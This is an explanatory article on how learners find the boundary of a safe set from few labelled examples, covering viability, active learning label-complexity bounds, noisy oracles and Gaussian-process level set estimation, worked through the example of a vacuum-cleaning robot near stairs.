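# Learning the boundary of a safe set from few labelled examples

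## What is a safe set, and what does a label say about it?

A safe set is the collection of states that a system may enter, or actions that it may take, without unacceptable harm. The idea comes from control engineering, and it matters just as much in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trying actions and collecting rewards. Sometimes an engineer can write the safe set down, for instance as a minimum distance from every wall, but often nobody can. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets. A spill is easy to see in a picture but very hard to express as a formula over positions and distances. People can still label examples as safe or unsafe, and a program can fit a boundary to those labels. Getting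 a label can take a minute of an expert's time or an hour of simulation, and sometimes it damages a machine, so the practical problem is to find the boundary from few labels.

*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) uses the example of a robot that learns to vacuum a house and must not roll off the staircase. The robot's *state* is everything about its situation that affects what happens next, such as its position, heading and speed. An *action* is what it does in the next moment, such as driving on, turning or braking. A *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. In a constrained decision problem, the goal is to find the policy that earns the most reward among those that keep to a safety limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes limits that apply to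 a whole run, such as a cap on the average number of visits to unsafe states, and limits that must hold at every step. A safe set fits most naturally with a limit that must hold at every step.

Bennett and colleagues classify each pair of state and action as safe or unsafe. For example, a robot can safely drive at full speed in the middle of the living room, but not at the top of the stairs. An unknown function assigns +1 to every safe pair and −1 to every unsafe one. The learner can find out its value only by asking an *oracle*, which is whatever supplies the answers. The oracle can be the owner looking at pictures, a trial with the real robot, or a simulation. Each request is a *query*, and each answer is a *label*. The model that the learner fits to the labels is a *learned constraint*.

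Such a model can make a *false-safe* error, where it allows something unsafe and the robot goes down the stairs, or a *false-unsafe* error, where it forbids something safe and the robot leaves the landing uncleaned. Counting mistakes does not distinguish between them. A constraint that is right about 99% of the floor is useless if the remaining 1% is the strip along the top step.

### Harmless now, but doomed

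Suppose the robot cleans at 0.6 metres per second, needs 30 cm to stop, and steers too slowly to avoid the stairs. If it is at rest 20 cm from the top step, it is in no danger. If it is at the same spot and moving towards the stairs at 0.6 metres per second, it is still unharmed, but it will fall whatever it does next.

Control theorists distinguish two sets. The *failure set* contains the states in which the harm has already happened. The *viability kernel* contains the states from which some choice of actions can keep the system out of the failure set permanently. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) point out in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* that avoiding the failure set at each step is not enough, because the controller can still enter a state that belongs to neither set. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) give two examples of such a state in *Dyna-Style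 Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*: a robot that has stumbled past recovery but has not yet hit the ground, and a car on a slope with an engine too weak to climb back.

Eisele and colleagues call every state outside the failure set "safe", and they note that other researchers reserve the word for viable states. The stricter usage suits a boundary that a machine has to respect, because it excludes doomed states, where failure can no longer be avoided. When random disturbances are unbounded, avoiding failure forever is too strict a requirement, so Eisele and colleagues require only that some policy avoid failure for a fixed number of steps with high probability.

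Given a *safety margin*, a number ℓ(s) that tells how far the state s lies from the limit and turns negative in the failure set, there is a standard way to find the doomed states. Nakamura and colleagues state it as

V(s) = min { ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) },

where f(s, a) is the state that follows when the system takes action a in state s. V(s) is therefore the smallest margin that the system will meet along its best possible future. Take the distance to the top step as the robot's margin. At rest at 20 cm, both ℓ and V are 20, because the robot can stay put. At full speed ℓ is still 20, but V is −10: the hardest braking would end 10 cm beyond the edge. Any state with a negative V has either failed already or is doomed.

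The same reasoning applies to state-action pairs. Massiani and colleagues count a pair as viable if the state it leads to is viable. At full speed and 35 cm from the edge, braking is safe, but driving on for another tenth of a second is not, because it uses up 6 cm and leaves 29 cm, which is 1 cm less than the braking distance.

### Which question the oracle answers

A photograph of the robot 20 cm from the stairs looks the same whether the robot is parked or moving at full speed, so the owner cannot give it a single label that is right for both. A wrong label may mean that the owner judged only what was visible at that moment, without forecasting what would happen next. It may instead mean that the record lacks the information needed for a forecast, in which case more care would not help.

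Nakamura and colleagues ask people only to label images as safe or unsafe, according to whether a failure is visible. They fit a classifier to these labels, then approximate V inside a *world model*, a neural network trained on recorded behaviour to predict what each action leads to. The world model predicts what will happen so that the labeller doesn't have to, but the assurance extends only as far as the data used to train the world model and the classifier.

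*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (Low and Kumar, 2024) deals with missing information by labelling a whole stretch of behaviour. A five-second clip of the vacuum cleaner, for example, shows its speed. The paper defines a stretch as safe only if every part of it is safe. An "unsafe" label doesn't identify which moment was unsafe, so the model has to infer that from many labelled clips.

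Bennett and colleagues ask whether a given action is safe in a given state. For the answer to account for doomed states, the person giving it has to forecast what will happen after the action. They also assume a policy known to take only safe actions, and suggest that for the cleaning robot it could be "don't move". This is reasonable for a machine that stops instantly, but one with a 30 cm braking distance can get into states where no safe action exists, so the assumption is stronger than it seems.

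### Five labels on a line

In this example, the robot always heads for the stairs at full speed and the action is always "brake now", so only the distance to the edge varies. The learner assumes that braking is safe at or beyond a single threshold distance and unsafe closer in. It is given five labels but not the true threshold, which is 30 cm.

| Distance when braking starts | Label | Thresholds that the label rules out |
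|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | unsafe | 10 cm or less |
| 25 cm | unsafe | 25 cm or less |
| 60 cm | safe | more than 60 cm |
| 90 cm | safe | more than 90 cm |
| 150 cm | safe | more than 150 cm |

The *version space* is the set of all candidate boundaries that agree with every label so far, which here means every threshold above 25 cm and up to 60 cm. The *region of disagreement* is the set of points on which those candidates give different answers, here the distances between 25 and 60 cm. For example, braking at 40 cm is safe if the threshold is 35 cm and unsafe if it is 50 cm, and both thresholds fit all five labels. At 75 cm, every threshold in the version space gives the same answer. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* describes a learner that infers the label wherever the candidates agree and asks only where they differ. The labels at 10, 90 and 150 cm add nothing to those at 25 and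 60 cm, but a query at about 42 cm would halve the version space whichever label it returned.

In *active learning*, the learner picks which examples to have labelled. Its *label complexity* is the number of labels it needs to reach a given accuracy with a given confidence. This number depends on how fast the region of disagreement shrinks.

The robot has to clean in the meantime, so it must act on some threshold. *Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, 1994) describes the two extremes of a version space, the "most specific" and "most general" candidates. Under the most specific candidate here, braking is safe only at 60 cm or more. This is an *inner approximation*, a learned set that lies wholly inside the true safe set. It makes no false-safe errors, but it excludes the strip between 30 and 60 cm, where braking is also safe. A threshold of 26 cm fits the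 labels equally well but would let the robot brake too late.

All of this assumes that there is a single threshold. If a loose rug 120 cm from the edge slides with the robot when it brakes, no threshold is correct. The learner has already inferred that 120 cm is safe, so it will never request a label there. Bennett and colleagues make a general version of this assumption, that the true safety function is among the candidates, and call it a major limitation of their guarantees.

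For a system that moves, Massiani and colleagues also require that every permitted pair lead to a state in which the constraint permits at least one action. Suppose the learned constraint permits braking only at 60 cm or farther, and also permits driving on at 65 cm. Both permissions are correct, so the learned set can lie inside the safe set, but a robot that drives on at 65 cm is at 59 cm a tenth of a second later, where the constraint permits nothing.

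### A number instead of a yes or no

Suppose the oracle is a simulation that reports how much floor is left when the robot has stopped. Braking at 10 cm gives −20, and braking at 90 cm gives +60. If the learner knows that this margin rises in a straight line with distance, the two readings place the boundary at 30 cm, where the line crosses zero. Yes-or-no labels at the same two points would leave every distance between them undecided. Bennett and colleagues make the same comparison. They add noise only to the measured values, which favours the yes-or-no labels, but the measured values still leave a far smaller region of disagreement.

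A numerical reading such as +2 cm also shows that the limit is close, whereas the label "safe" is the same at 32 cm as at three metres. But many oracles cannot supply a number. Bennett and colleagues consider yes-or-no answers more natural for people to give, and Low and Kumar stress how hard it is to assign correct numerical values to safety. Measured margins are mostly available when the oracle is an instrument or a simulation.

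Few real margins are linear, and the usual tool for nonlinear ones is a *Gaussian process*. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) describes how it works. The learner starts from a probability distribution over functions, which encodes prior beliefs such as smoothness. Each measurement updates that distribution, which gives a best estimate μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x) at every point x. The uncertainty is typically small near the measurements and grows away from them. The lower and upper confidence bounds are μ(x) − βσ(x) and μ(x) + βσ(x), with β chosen so that the true function stays between them everywhere with high probability. How reliable the bounds are depends on the assumptions used to choose β. The learner treats a point as safe only if its lower bound clears the safety threshold. With β = 2, an estimated clearance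 of 12 cm and an uncertainty of 5 cm give bounds of 2 and 22 cm, and the point passes. If the uncertainty is 8 cm instead, the lower bound is −4 cm and the point fails.

### What a query can cost

The price of a wrong guess depends on where the labels come from, and three situations call for different methods.

The mildest situation is labelling stored or simulated cases. The data already exist, so a query takes only effort. In a test with a simulated car, Nakamura and colleagues collected 2,000 random drives of up to 100 steps each and had software that knew the car's true position label every image. Low and Kumar likewise labelled behaviour saved from earlier training runs. A human oracle would provide far fewer labels, but obtaining them would still be harmless. Bennett and colleagues study a borderline case. Their oracle answers between runs, at no risk, but only about states that the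 robot has already visited, so the robot must first reach those states through safe actions. Their algorithm, SABRE, addresses this problem.

In other cases the learner has to experiment, and violations are tolerable while it does. *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) considers a manufacturer choosing a controller for a self-driving car. The manufacturer may test dangerous controllers in simulation, as long as its final recommendation is safe. The learner can then use failures as data. Massiani and colleagues let a simulated toy hovercraft learn its constraint over 20 short runs, and it entered the failure set four times.

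The hardest situation is when each query can itself do harm. Fiedler and colleagues describe engineers who tune a controller on a physical machine and can evaluate a setting only by running the machine with it. The vacuum cleaner poses the same problem if the only way to learn whether it can brake at 42 cm is to drive it towards the real stairs.

The halving trick from the line of five labels fails here, and it has no simple replacement when labels are yes-or-no. A query that is certain to be safe lies outside the region of disagreement, so its label is already known and adds no information. Every informative query therefore carries some risk. Measuring the margin helps, because a reading taken well inside the safe set can still narrow the bounds farther out. Even then, as Fiedler and colleagues observe, no algorithm can succeed without additional assumptions. The most common assumption is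 a starting set of points already known to be safe. Their method also assumes a known limit on how steeply the margin can change between points.

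## How many labels does the boundary need in principle?

The robot starts to brake at some distance from the top step, which we scale so that 0 is at the step and 1 is three metres away. Braking is safe if it starts at or above some threshold t, which the learner does not know. The cases the robot meets are spread evenly over the scale. They are stored or simulated, so a query takes effort but does no harm.

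Suppose a cautious learner has n randomly drawn, labelled cases and acts on the inner approximation, which permits braking only at or beyond the shortest distance labelled safe. It wrongly refuses the distances between t and that shortest distance. These can include more than a share ε of all cases only if all n labelled cases missed the range from t to t + ε. Each case misses that range with probability 1 − ε, so all n miss it with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this probability falls to 5% at n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2, so the learner needs 2,995 labels to keep it below 5%.

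A learner that chooses its queries can start in the middle. Braking at 0.5 is safe, so the threshold lies at or below 0.5. Braking at 0.25 and at 0.125 is also safe, but braking at 0.0625, or about 19 cm, is not. Each label halves the stretch in which the threshold can lie, so the length of that stretch after k labels is 2⁻ᵏ. Ten labels leave 1/1,024 of the scale, about 3 mm. The cautious learner takes the upper end of the stretch and is now certain to wrongly refuse less than 0.001 of the cases. Castro and Nowak, in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning* (2007), take the midpoint instead. This halves the largest possible error, which saves one label, but the midpoint can lie on the unsafe side.

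Bisection on the scale itself works only if the cases are spread evenly. If the robot starts to brake mostly between 30 and 40 cm, a 3 mm strip there can hold far more than a thousandth of the cases. *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (Dasgupta, 2005) describes a version that works for any spread. The learner draws a pool of unlabelled cases, sorts them by distance and bisects the sorted list. With 2,995 cases there are 2,996 places where the labels can switch from unsafe to safe, and 12 queries are enough to find the right one. That place determines all 2,995 labels, though the learner still has to draw all 2,995 cases.

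### Asking only where the candidates disagree

Most boundaries have no order in which to sort the cases. The algorithm of Cohn and colleagues, which others call CAL after its authors' initials, needs none. It goes through a stream of unlabelled cases like this:

1. Start with every candidate boundary in the version space.
2. Draw the next case.
3. If all the surviving candidates give the same answer for it, record that answer and ask nobody.
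4. If they differ, query the oracle and discard every candidate that the label contradicts.
5. Return to step 2 until the stream has supplied enough cases, then output a surviving candidate.

If the true boundary is among the candidates and the labels are correct, the answers recorded in step 3 are also correct. CAL therefore ends with n correctly labelled cases, and its result is as good as that of a learner that requested all n labels.

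For the threshold, case number k falls in the region of disagreement only if it lies closer to the threshold than all earlier cases on its side. By symmetry, the chance that the latest of k cases is the closest on the safe side is at most 1/k, and the same holds for the unsafe side. The expected number of queries is therefore at most 2(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), which is about 17 for n = 2,995. CAL needs a few more labels than bisection because it queries the next undecided case, which is seldom in the middle of the region of disagreement.

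| Largest share ε wrongly refused | Random labels, 95% confidence | CAL on the same cases, average at most | Bisecting the same cases | Bisecting an even scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 13 | 9 | 7 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 17 | 12 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 22 | 15 | 14 |

Step 3 is the hardest to compute. Cohn and colleagues could do it exactly only for simple classes of candidates. For neural networks, they trained two copies on the same labels, pushing one to label as few points positive as possible and the other as many as possible. They then queried the points where the two disagreed. These points cover only part of the true region of disagreement.

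### From one threshold to general boundaries

The formula (1 − ε)ⁿ also gives the number of random labels needed for richer classes. A candidate that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases agrees with all n random labels with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With N candidates, the chance that at least one such candidate agrees with all n labels is at most N(1 − ε)ⁿ, so about (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε labels are enough for confidence 1 − δ. There are infinitely many thresholds and planes, but they can label n given cases in only a limited number of ways, and the bound then depends on that number instead of N.

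The *VC dimension* d, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures how fast the number of labellings grows with the number of cases. It is the size of the largest set of points that the candidates can label in every way. For thresholds d is 1, because a threshold can make any single point safe or unsafe, but no threshold makes the nearer of two points safe and the farther one unsafe. For intervals d is 2, and for straight lines in a plane it is 3. A class of VC dimension d yields at most about nᵈ labellings of n cases, so d replaces ln N, up to a logarithmic factor. A passive learner, which gets labels for random cases, therefore needs on the order of d/ε labels.

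CAL's label count also depends on how widely the good candidates disagree. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (Sharma, 2026) gives the standard definition of the *disagreement coefficient* θ, which measures this. D(r) is the share of cases on which at least two candidates disagree, counting only candidates that differ from the true boundary on at most a share r of cases. The coefficient θ is the largest value of D(r)/r for any r above ε. For thresholds, these candidates lie within a share r of cases on either side of the true boundary, so D(r) is at most 2r and θ is 2.

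Now suppose that every surviving candidate errs on at most a share r. CAL then queries a new case with probability at most θr. To halve the error, it has to go through about d/r cases, so it queries about θd of them, whatever r is. It takes log₂(1/ε) halvings to get from an error of 1 to an error of ε, and the total comes to roughly

θ · d · log(1/ε),

leaving out smaller logarithmic factors. With d = 10, θ = 5 and ε = 0.001, this is about 500 labels, against 10,000 for the passive learner.

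*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound of this form for queries to people. A person sees two motions of a robot and says which is better, and the learner queries only pairs for which its remaining models of the person's preferences predict different answers.

The result helps little if θ is as large as 1/ε. Whether it is depends on the candidates, the true boundary and how the cases are distributed. Sharma studies flat boundaries in three or more dimensions and finds that the worst-case coefficient rises from the order of log(1/ε) to the order of 1/ε as the distribution's tails get heavier. Cohn and colleagues noticed the problem before the coefficient had a name. With a large neural network, the candidates can differ almost everywhere until the boundary is well learned, because the remaining errors, though small in total,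 could be in so many places. Selective querying may therefore start to help such a model only after most of the learning is done.

### Unsafe pockets

The loose rug from the earlier example is 15 cm wide and covers 0.05 of the scale, and braking on it is unsafe. Ignoring the stairs, we assume that braking anywhere else is safe, and that the learner knows the rug's width but not where it is or whether there is a rug at all.

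A "safe" label at one point now gives very little information about points more than 15 cm away. Suppose the scale is divided into 1/w slots, where w is the pocket's width as a fraction of the scale, and the pocket fills one of them. Each "safe" answer then rules out one slot. If the pocket's slot was chosen at random, the learner has to try about half the slots to have an even chance of finding it. Dasgupta pictures the candidates as a star, with "everything is safe" at the centre and one spoke for each possible pocket, so that each query cuts off only one spoke. No method of choosing queries avoids this, and more unlabelled data doesn't help.

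Once a query has hit the pocket, the number of further labels needed again grows only logarithmically with the precision required. Labelling a point every 15 cm is sure to hit the rug within 20 labels. Each of its edges then lies in a known gap of 15 cm, and seven more labels per edge narrow that gap to about 1 mm, for a total of at most 34. For a pocket 3 mm wide, finding it can take 1,000 labels. A learner that queries at random needs 2,995 labels to hit that pocket with 95% probability, by the same calculation as for the threshold. In Dasgupta's general form, it takes about 1/w labels to find the smaller of the two regions and about log(1/ε) to trace its edge.

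Cohn and colleagues show how a learner can miss one region of a set entirely. They trained a network to recognise points inside either of two separate triangles. In one run, the initial random sample contained no points from the right-hand triangle. A simple method that queried points where the network's output was uncertain then refined its estimate of the left-hand triangle for ten rounds and never found the other one.

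A learned constraint that permits everything errs only on the unsafe cases, which make up a share w of the total. If the target error ε is larger than w, this constraint meets the target without any labels. Detecting unsafe pockets of a certain size therefore requires setting ε below that size and collecting the labels needed to find them.

Hanneke (2012) proves in *Activized Learning* that, with noise-free labels and a finite VC dimension, any passive method can be turned into an active one that needs fewer labels in the limit, for every nontrivial true boundary and every distribution. This is compatible with Dasgupta's lower bound because the two results take the limit differently. Hanneke fixes the pocket and lets ε shrink, so the 1/w labels needed to find the pocket eventually become a small fraction of the total. Dasgupta allows a new pocket, as small as ε, for each level of accuracy.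 Nobody knows before labelling starts how small the smallest pocket is, so the lower bound is the better guide to how many labels safety requires.

Straight boundaries can also create pockets. Dasgupta places the cases on a circle and uses straight lines as the candidate boundaries. A line can cut off a tiny slice of the circle, which is a pocket for a learner that may ask only about cases on the circle. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014), by Hanneke and Yang, shows which classes have this problem. The *star number* of a class is the largest number of points that can be chosen so that, for each point, some candidate differs from a fixed baseline candidate at that point and none of the others. It is 2 for thresholds, and infinite for intervals and for lines in a plane. In the worst case, a learner that has to choose from a given pool needs about log(1/ε) labels if the star number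 is finite and about 1/ε if it is infinite.

A learner that can create its own cases, rather than choose from existing ones, needs fewer labels to learn a line. In *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, Wang and Dughmi (2026) find that such a learner needs only about log(1/ε) labels for lines in a plane, but still needs 1/ε for intervals. Any straight line that cuts a piece off a square cuts off at least one corner, so four queries at the corners reveal whether there is an unsafe side, however small. No comparable set of points reveals a small interval. If the true boundary of a safe set is straight, this result favours a simulator that accepts arbitrary states over a set of recorded ones.

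Choosing cases from a sufficiently rich pool can replace inventing them. Sharma proves this for flat boundaries through a known point, provided that cases occur in every direction from the point or in the opposite direction, and that no plane through the point has positive probability. The number of labels needed then grows with log(1/ε) again. In three or more dimensions, however, no pool size fixed in advance is enough for every distribution that meets both conditions, because some distribution will still require about 1/ε labels.

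Decision trees, which classify a case by a chain of tests on single variables, show how easily a class of candidates can include pockets. Two tests on one variable, such as "farther than 120 cm" and "nearer than 135 cm", are enough to describe the rug. In *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees*, Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues (2026) obtain a label count that is polynomial in a logarithm, but only if no path through the tree tests the same variable twice and the data lie on a regular grid. They show that relaxing these assumptions makes the label count grow polynomially again.

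### Labels that get worse near the boundary

So far we have assumed that the oracle is always right. Castro and Nowak allow it to make mistakes, and write η(x) for the probability that it answers "safe" at point x. The boundary is where η crosses one half.

Bisection still works with a noisy oracle if the oracle is clearly more accurate than a coin flip at every point. Suppose it is right 90% of the time. The learner keeps a probability for each possible position of the threshold and always queries the median. After a "safe" answer at 0.5, it multiplies the probabilities below 0.5 by 1.8 and those above by 0.2, so the next query is at 0.28 instead of 0.25. For a grid-based variant of this method, Castro and Nowak derive an expected error of at most √2 · exp(−nc²/2), where n is the number of labels and c is the oracle's accuracy minus 0.5, here 0.4. By that formula, 91 labels are enough for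 an error of 0.001, or 233 if the oracle is right only 75% of the time. Both numbers are much larger than the 10 needed without noise, but the number of labels still grows logarithmically with the inverse of the target error.

The guarantee holds only if mistakes are independent. A person who misjudges a picture will probably misjudge it again, in which case asking again adds no information.

The oracle is often reliable far from the boundary but close to guessing beside it. Castro and Nowak describe this with a parameter κ. Near the boundary, the distance of η from one half grows like |x − t|^(κ − 1). With κ = 1, η jumps at the boundary, which is the case just treated. With κ = 2, it passes through one half in a straight line. They consider κ = 2 the most likely case in practice, because small measurement errors in x smooth out a jump. If the robot's distance sensor is off by a centimetre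 or two, the cases it records as 30 cm include both stops and falls.

For κ = 2, choosing queries no longer gives an exponential advantage. The best possible error falls as 1/n when the learner chooses its queries and as n^(−2/3) when it doesn't. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.001 takes 1,000 labels with chosen queries and about 32,000 without. As κ grows further, the advantage shrinks towards zero because the labels near the boundary no longer show where it is.

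Even these figures are optimistic, because they measure error as *excess risk*, which weights each mistake by how lopsided the labels are at that point. A mistake where the oracle is split 51 to 49 hardly counts. But the safety of a robot at the top of the stairs depends on the position of the boundary. Castro and Nowak's proofs imply that for κ = 2 the error in position falls only as n^(−1/2) with chosen queries and n^(−1/3) with random ones. Placing the threshold to within a thousandth of the scale therefore takes on the order of a million chosen queries or a billion random ones.

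The right boundary to look for also depends on what η represents. If η reflects a person's uncertain judgement, the point where it crosses one half is a sensible estimate of the limit. But if it reflects real chance, such as a floor that is sometimes slippery, the robot falls half the time at that point, which is too often to be safe.

A learner can recover the saving by declining to classify some points. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) gives an algorithm that abstains only where the two labels are almost equally likely, and it needs exponentially fewer labels than passive learning or active learning without abstention. A safety system can treat every such point as unsafe, though this will misclassify some safe points along the boundary.

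### Irregular boundaries in many variables

A boundary in several variables is a curve or surface, and bisection finds only one point on it at a time. Castro and Nowak study boundaries that give the limit of one variable as a function of the others, such as the shortest safe braking distance as a function of speed and heading. For m variables, their method lays a grid over the other m − 1, searches along the remaining variable for the threshold at each grid point, and interpolates between the results.

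How fine the grid must be depends on the smoothness α of the boundary. With α = 1 the boundary may have kinks, and with α = 2 its slope changes gradually. Write ρ = (m − 1)/α. For m of 2 or more, the best achievable error after n labels, up to constants and logarithms, is

n^(−κ/(2κ + ρ − 2)) with chosen queries, and
n^(−κ/(2κ + ρ − 1)) with random ones.

No algorithm can beat these rates for every boundary of the given smoothness. The table shows how the number of labels needed grows for an error of 0.01, with α = 2 and labels that are clear right up to the boundary (κ = 1). It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so its entries don't estimate how many labels a real problem would need.

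| Variables m | Chosen queries | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 7 | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

The middle column is the number of lines. Between lines 0.1 apart, a boundary whose slope changes gradually differs from a straight interpolation by about 0.1², or 0.01. With this spacing, each further variable multiplies the number of lines by ten. Each line needs only a logarithmic number of labels, but the number of lines can't be reduced. The vacuum cleaner's position, heading and speed already make four variables, and if the boundary may have kinks, four variables need a million labels instead of the thousand in the table. Choosing the queries still reduces the number of labels by a factor of 100 in every row.

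The method requires α and κ in advance, and *An Adaptive Strategy for Active Learning with Smooth Decision Boundary* (2017) develops a strategy for when they are unknown. A stricter condition is that each line crosses the boundary exactly once, which rules out pockets such as a rug in the middle of the floor. Searching for such a pocket takes additional labels.

### What the logarithm rests on

The count θ · d · log(1/ε) applies when the true boundary is among the candidates. Suppose the candidates are all thresholds, but the floor has both stairs and a rug. If CAL gets a "safe" label at 60 cm early on, it never requests a label on the rug, as in the earlier example. If it first gets an "unsafe" label on the rug, it discards the correct threshold of 30 cm and marks as unsafe every point closer to the stairs than the rug is.

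*Agnostic* methods don't assume that any candidate is free of errors, and aim to do nearly as well as the best one. If the best candidate errs on a share ν of cases, then for some distributions every active learner needs on the order of (ν/ε)² labels to come within ε of that error rate. With a rug that covers 5% of the scale (ν = 0.05) and ε = 0.001, this is about 2,500 labels, constants aside, while a passive learner needs about 50,000. Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, shows that for every class the leading term in the label count is smaller than the passive one by a factor proportional to ν. Earlier general bounds also multiplied this term by the disagreement coefficient or a similar quantity. Even the best threshold still permits braking on the rug, however many labels the learner has.

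CAL and plain bisection also assume that every label is correct. Xie and colleagues prove that in their method a single false answer permanently removes the true candidate. The same can happen in the stairs bisection above, where the fourth query concerns braking at 19 cm, which is unsafe. If the oracle mistakenly answers "safe", the six remaining queries all go to shorter distances. The oracle correctly answers "unsafe" to each, so nothing contradicts the mistake, and the learner ends up permitting the robot to brake at 19 cm when it needs 30. Xie and colleagues guard against this by collecting answers in batches and assuming that up to a stated share of each batch may be false. A single contradiction then no longer eliminates a candidate, but the cuts are smaller.

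Finally, the cases must all come from one fixed distribution, because ε is a share of the cases drawn from it. If a new policy brings the robot into the misjudged strip fifty times as often, an error of 0.001 becomes 0.05. The learner also needs some knowledge of the distribution, because without it, as Wang and Dughmi point out, all the cases that matter could lie where the learner never asked for labels. Learning from several distributions at once is harder than learning from one. According to *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (2025), an active method for that problem can need more labels than a passive one when the disagreement coefficient is large. A robot that is still learning its task faces a similar problem. Bennett and colleagues note that it may produce a different distribution in every run, so their algorithm SABRE keeps the set of permitted policies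 fixed during each stage of labelling.

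## Which questions gain the most from each label?

When violations during learning do no lasting harm, the learner can query any state, including an obviously dangerous one. The label counts so far mostly apply to yes-or-no answers and a learner that has to map the whole boundary. A measured margin, a narrower goal or a richer answer can each reduce the number of queries.

### Measuring where the classification is still open

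*Level set estimation* is the task of finding where an unknown function lies above or below a threshold, using as few measurements as possible. *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee* (Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of car designers who want to find every design that keeps a head-injury score below a limit, but must run an expensive crash simulation to test each one.

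The usual tool is again a Gaussian process. As before, a point counts as safe once its lower bound clears the threshold. The learner now also classifies a point as unsafe once its upper bound falls below the threshold, and it spends further measurements only on points whose interval still straddles it. Here are four situations in which the vacuum cleaner might brake, with a threshold of zero clearance and bounds two uncertainties either side of the estimate:

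| Situation | Estimated clearance | Uncertainty | Bounds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 cm | 5 cm | 2 to 22 cm | safe |
| B | 12 cm | 8 cm | −4 to 28 cm | open |
| C | 0.2 cm | 0.3 cm | −0.4 to 0.8 cm | open |
| D | −15 cm | 6 cm | −27 to −3 cm | unsafe |

Always measuring next where the classification is least certain can use many labels on a single point. Under the model, B has a 93% chance of being safe and C only 75%, so this rule picks C. But C's clearance is already known to within a few millimetres, and if the true value is almost exactly zero, the rule can keep picking C for a very long time while B's classification stays uncertain.

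Ngo and colleagues prevent this with a small constant ε. Their method measures the point with the highest score

σ(x) / max(ε, |μ(x) − h|),

where μ is the estimate, σ the uncertainty and h the threshold. Without ε, C scores 1.5 and B scores 0.67. With ε = 1 cm, C's score drops to 0.3 and the learner moves on to B.

The method guarantees that, after enough measurements, any given point has at least a 95% chance (for β = 2) of being either classified correctly or still open and within 2ε of the threshold. Halving ε takes at least four times as many measurements. The 95% applies to each point separately and assumes that the Gaussian process describes the margin correctly, so a few unsafe points can still be classified as safe. A cautious user would treat every open point as unsafe.

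Ngo and colleagues tested their method on six problems, and it was more accurate than four older methods on all of them. One problem was to find how far handwritten digits can be scaled, rotated and sheared before a neural network misreads more than 4% of them. The advantage was largest where the target region filled less than 8% of the space and was scattered in many pieces, because the older methods tended to keep refining a piece they had already found. The advantage was small where the target was one connected region. With a very small ε, the new method also stayed near known pieces, and with a large one it took measurements far from any boundary. The researchers selected ε from five values, which may not be practical when each label takes a lot of time or money to obtain.

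A learner can also classify whole regions at once. *Multiscale Gaussian Process Level Set Estimation* (Shekhar and Javidi, 2019) divides the space into cells, measures at their centres, and widens the bounds by V, a limit on how much the margin is likely to vary within a cell. Suppose V is 10 cm. If the lower bound at the centre is 14 cm, the whole cell clears the threshold by at least 4 cm and needs no more measurements. If it is 6 cm, the cell stays unclassified. The learner then measures at the centre until the uncertainty there is smaller than V, and splits the cell in two. Cells far from the boundary stay large, so most measurements go to the small cells beside it.

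Shekhar and Javidi measure error as the largest distance from the threshold at any misclassified point, rather than as the share of misjudged cases used above. If the learner wrongly permits a pocket where the robot would overshoot by 20 cm, the error is 20 cm, however small the pocket. This measure suits safety better, but the guarantee depends on V, because a pocket deeper than V allows can lie inside a cell that the learner has already declared safe.

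### When the sensor has to travel

Bisection needs few measurements, but it sends the sensor back and forth across the interval. For a drone mapping wildfire smoke over a hundred kilometres, flying may take more time than measuring. *A Finite-Horizon Approach to Active Level Set Estimation* (Kearns, Jedynak and Lipor, 2023) fixes the number of measurements and minimises the expected length of the remaining interval plus λ times the distance travelled.

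With λ = 0, the best plan is bisection. With λ = 1 and two measurements, the sensor should first go 21% of the way into the interval and then 25% of the way into whatever remains. On average it travels 0.38 of the original length, compared with 0.75 for bisection, and leaves an expected interval of 0.41 instead of 0.25. In longer plans, the steps also start as small fractions of the remaining interval and grow, because a large fraction of a short interval is still a short distance. On real air-quality data, Kearns and colleagues report about one fifth of the error of competing methods while using less than half the resources. Much like Castro and Nowak, they trace a boundary in the plane by searching along a series of lines, so they also need the boundary to cross each line only once.

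### Looking for separate safe regions

All these methods search within fixed limits. Chen and Fuge (2017), in *Active Expansion Sampling for Learning Feasible Domains in an Unbounded Input Space*, point out that an engineer often doesn't know where to set them. Narrow limits can leave out a whole region of acceptable designs, and wide ones waste queries. Their method has no outer limits and needs only yes-or-no labels. After each answer it works as follows:

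1. Fit a Gaussian process classifier to all labels so far.
2. Draw candidate points around the last query. For each, compute the probability that the classifier is wrong by more than a chosen margin.
3. Keep the candidates for which this probability exceeds a cutoff. If some of them look safe and others unsafe, the nearby boundary is still uncertain, so query one of them.
4. Otherwise, go to the labelled point farthest from the centre of the known safe points, draw new candidates around it and continue outwards.

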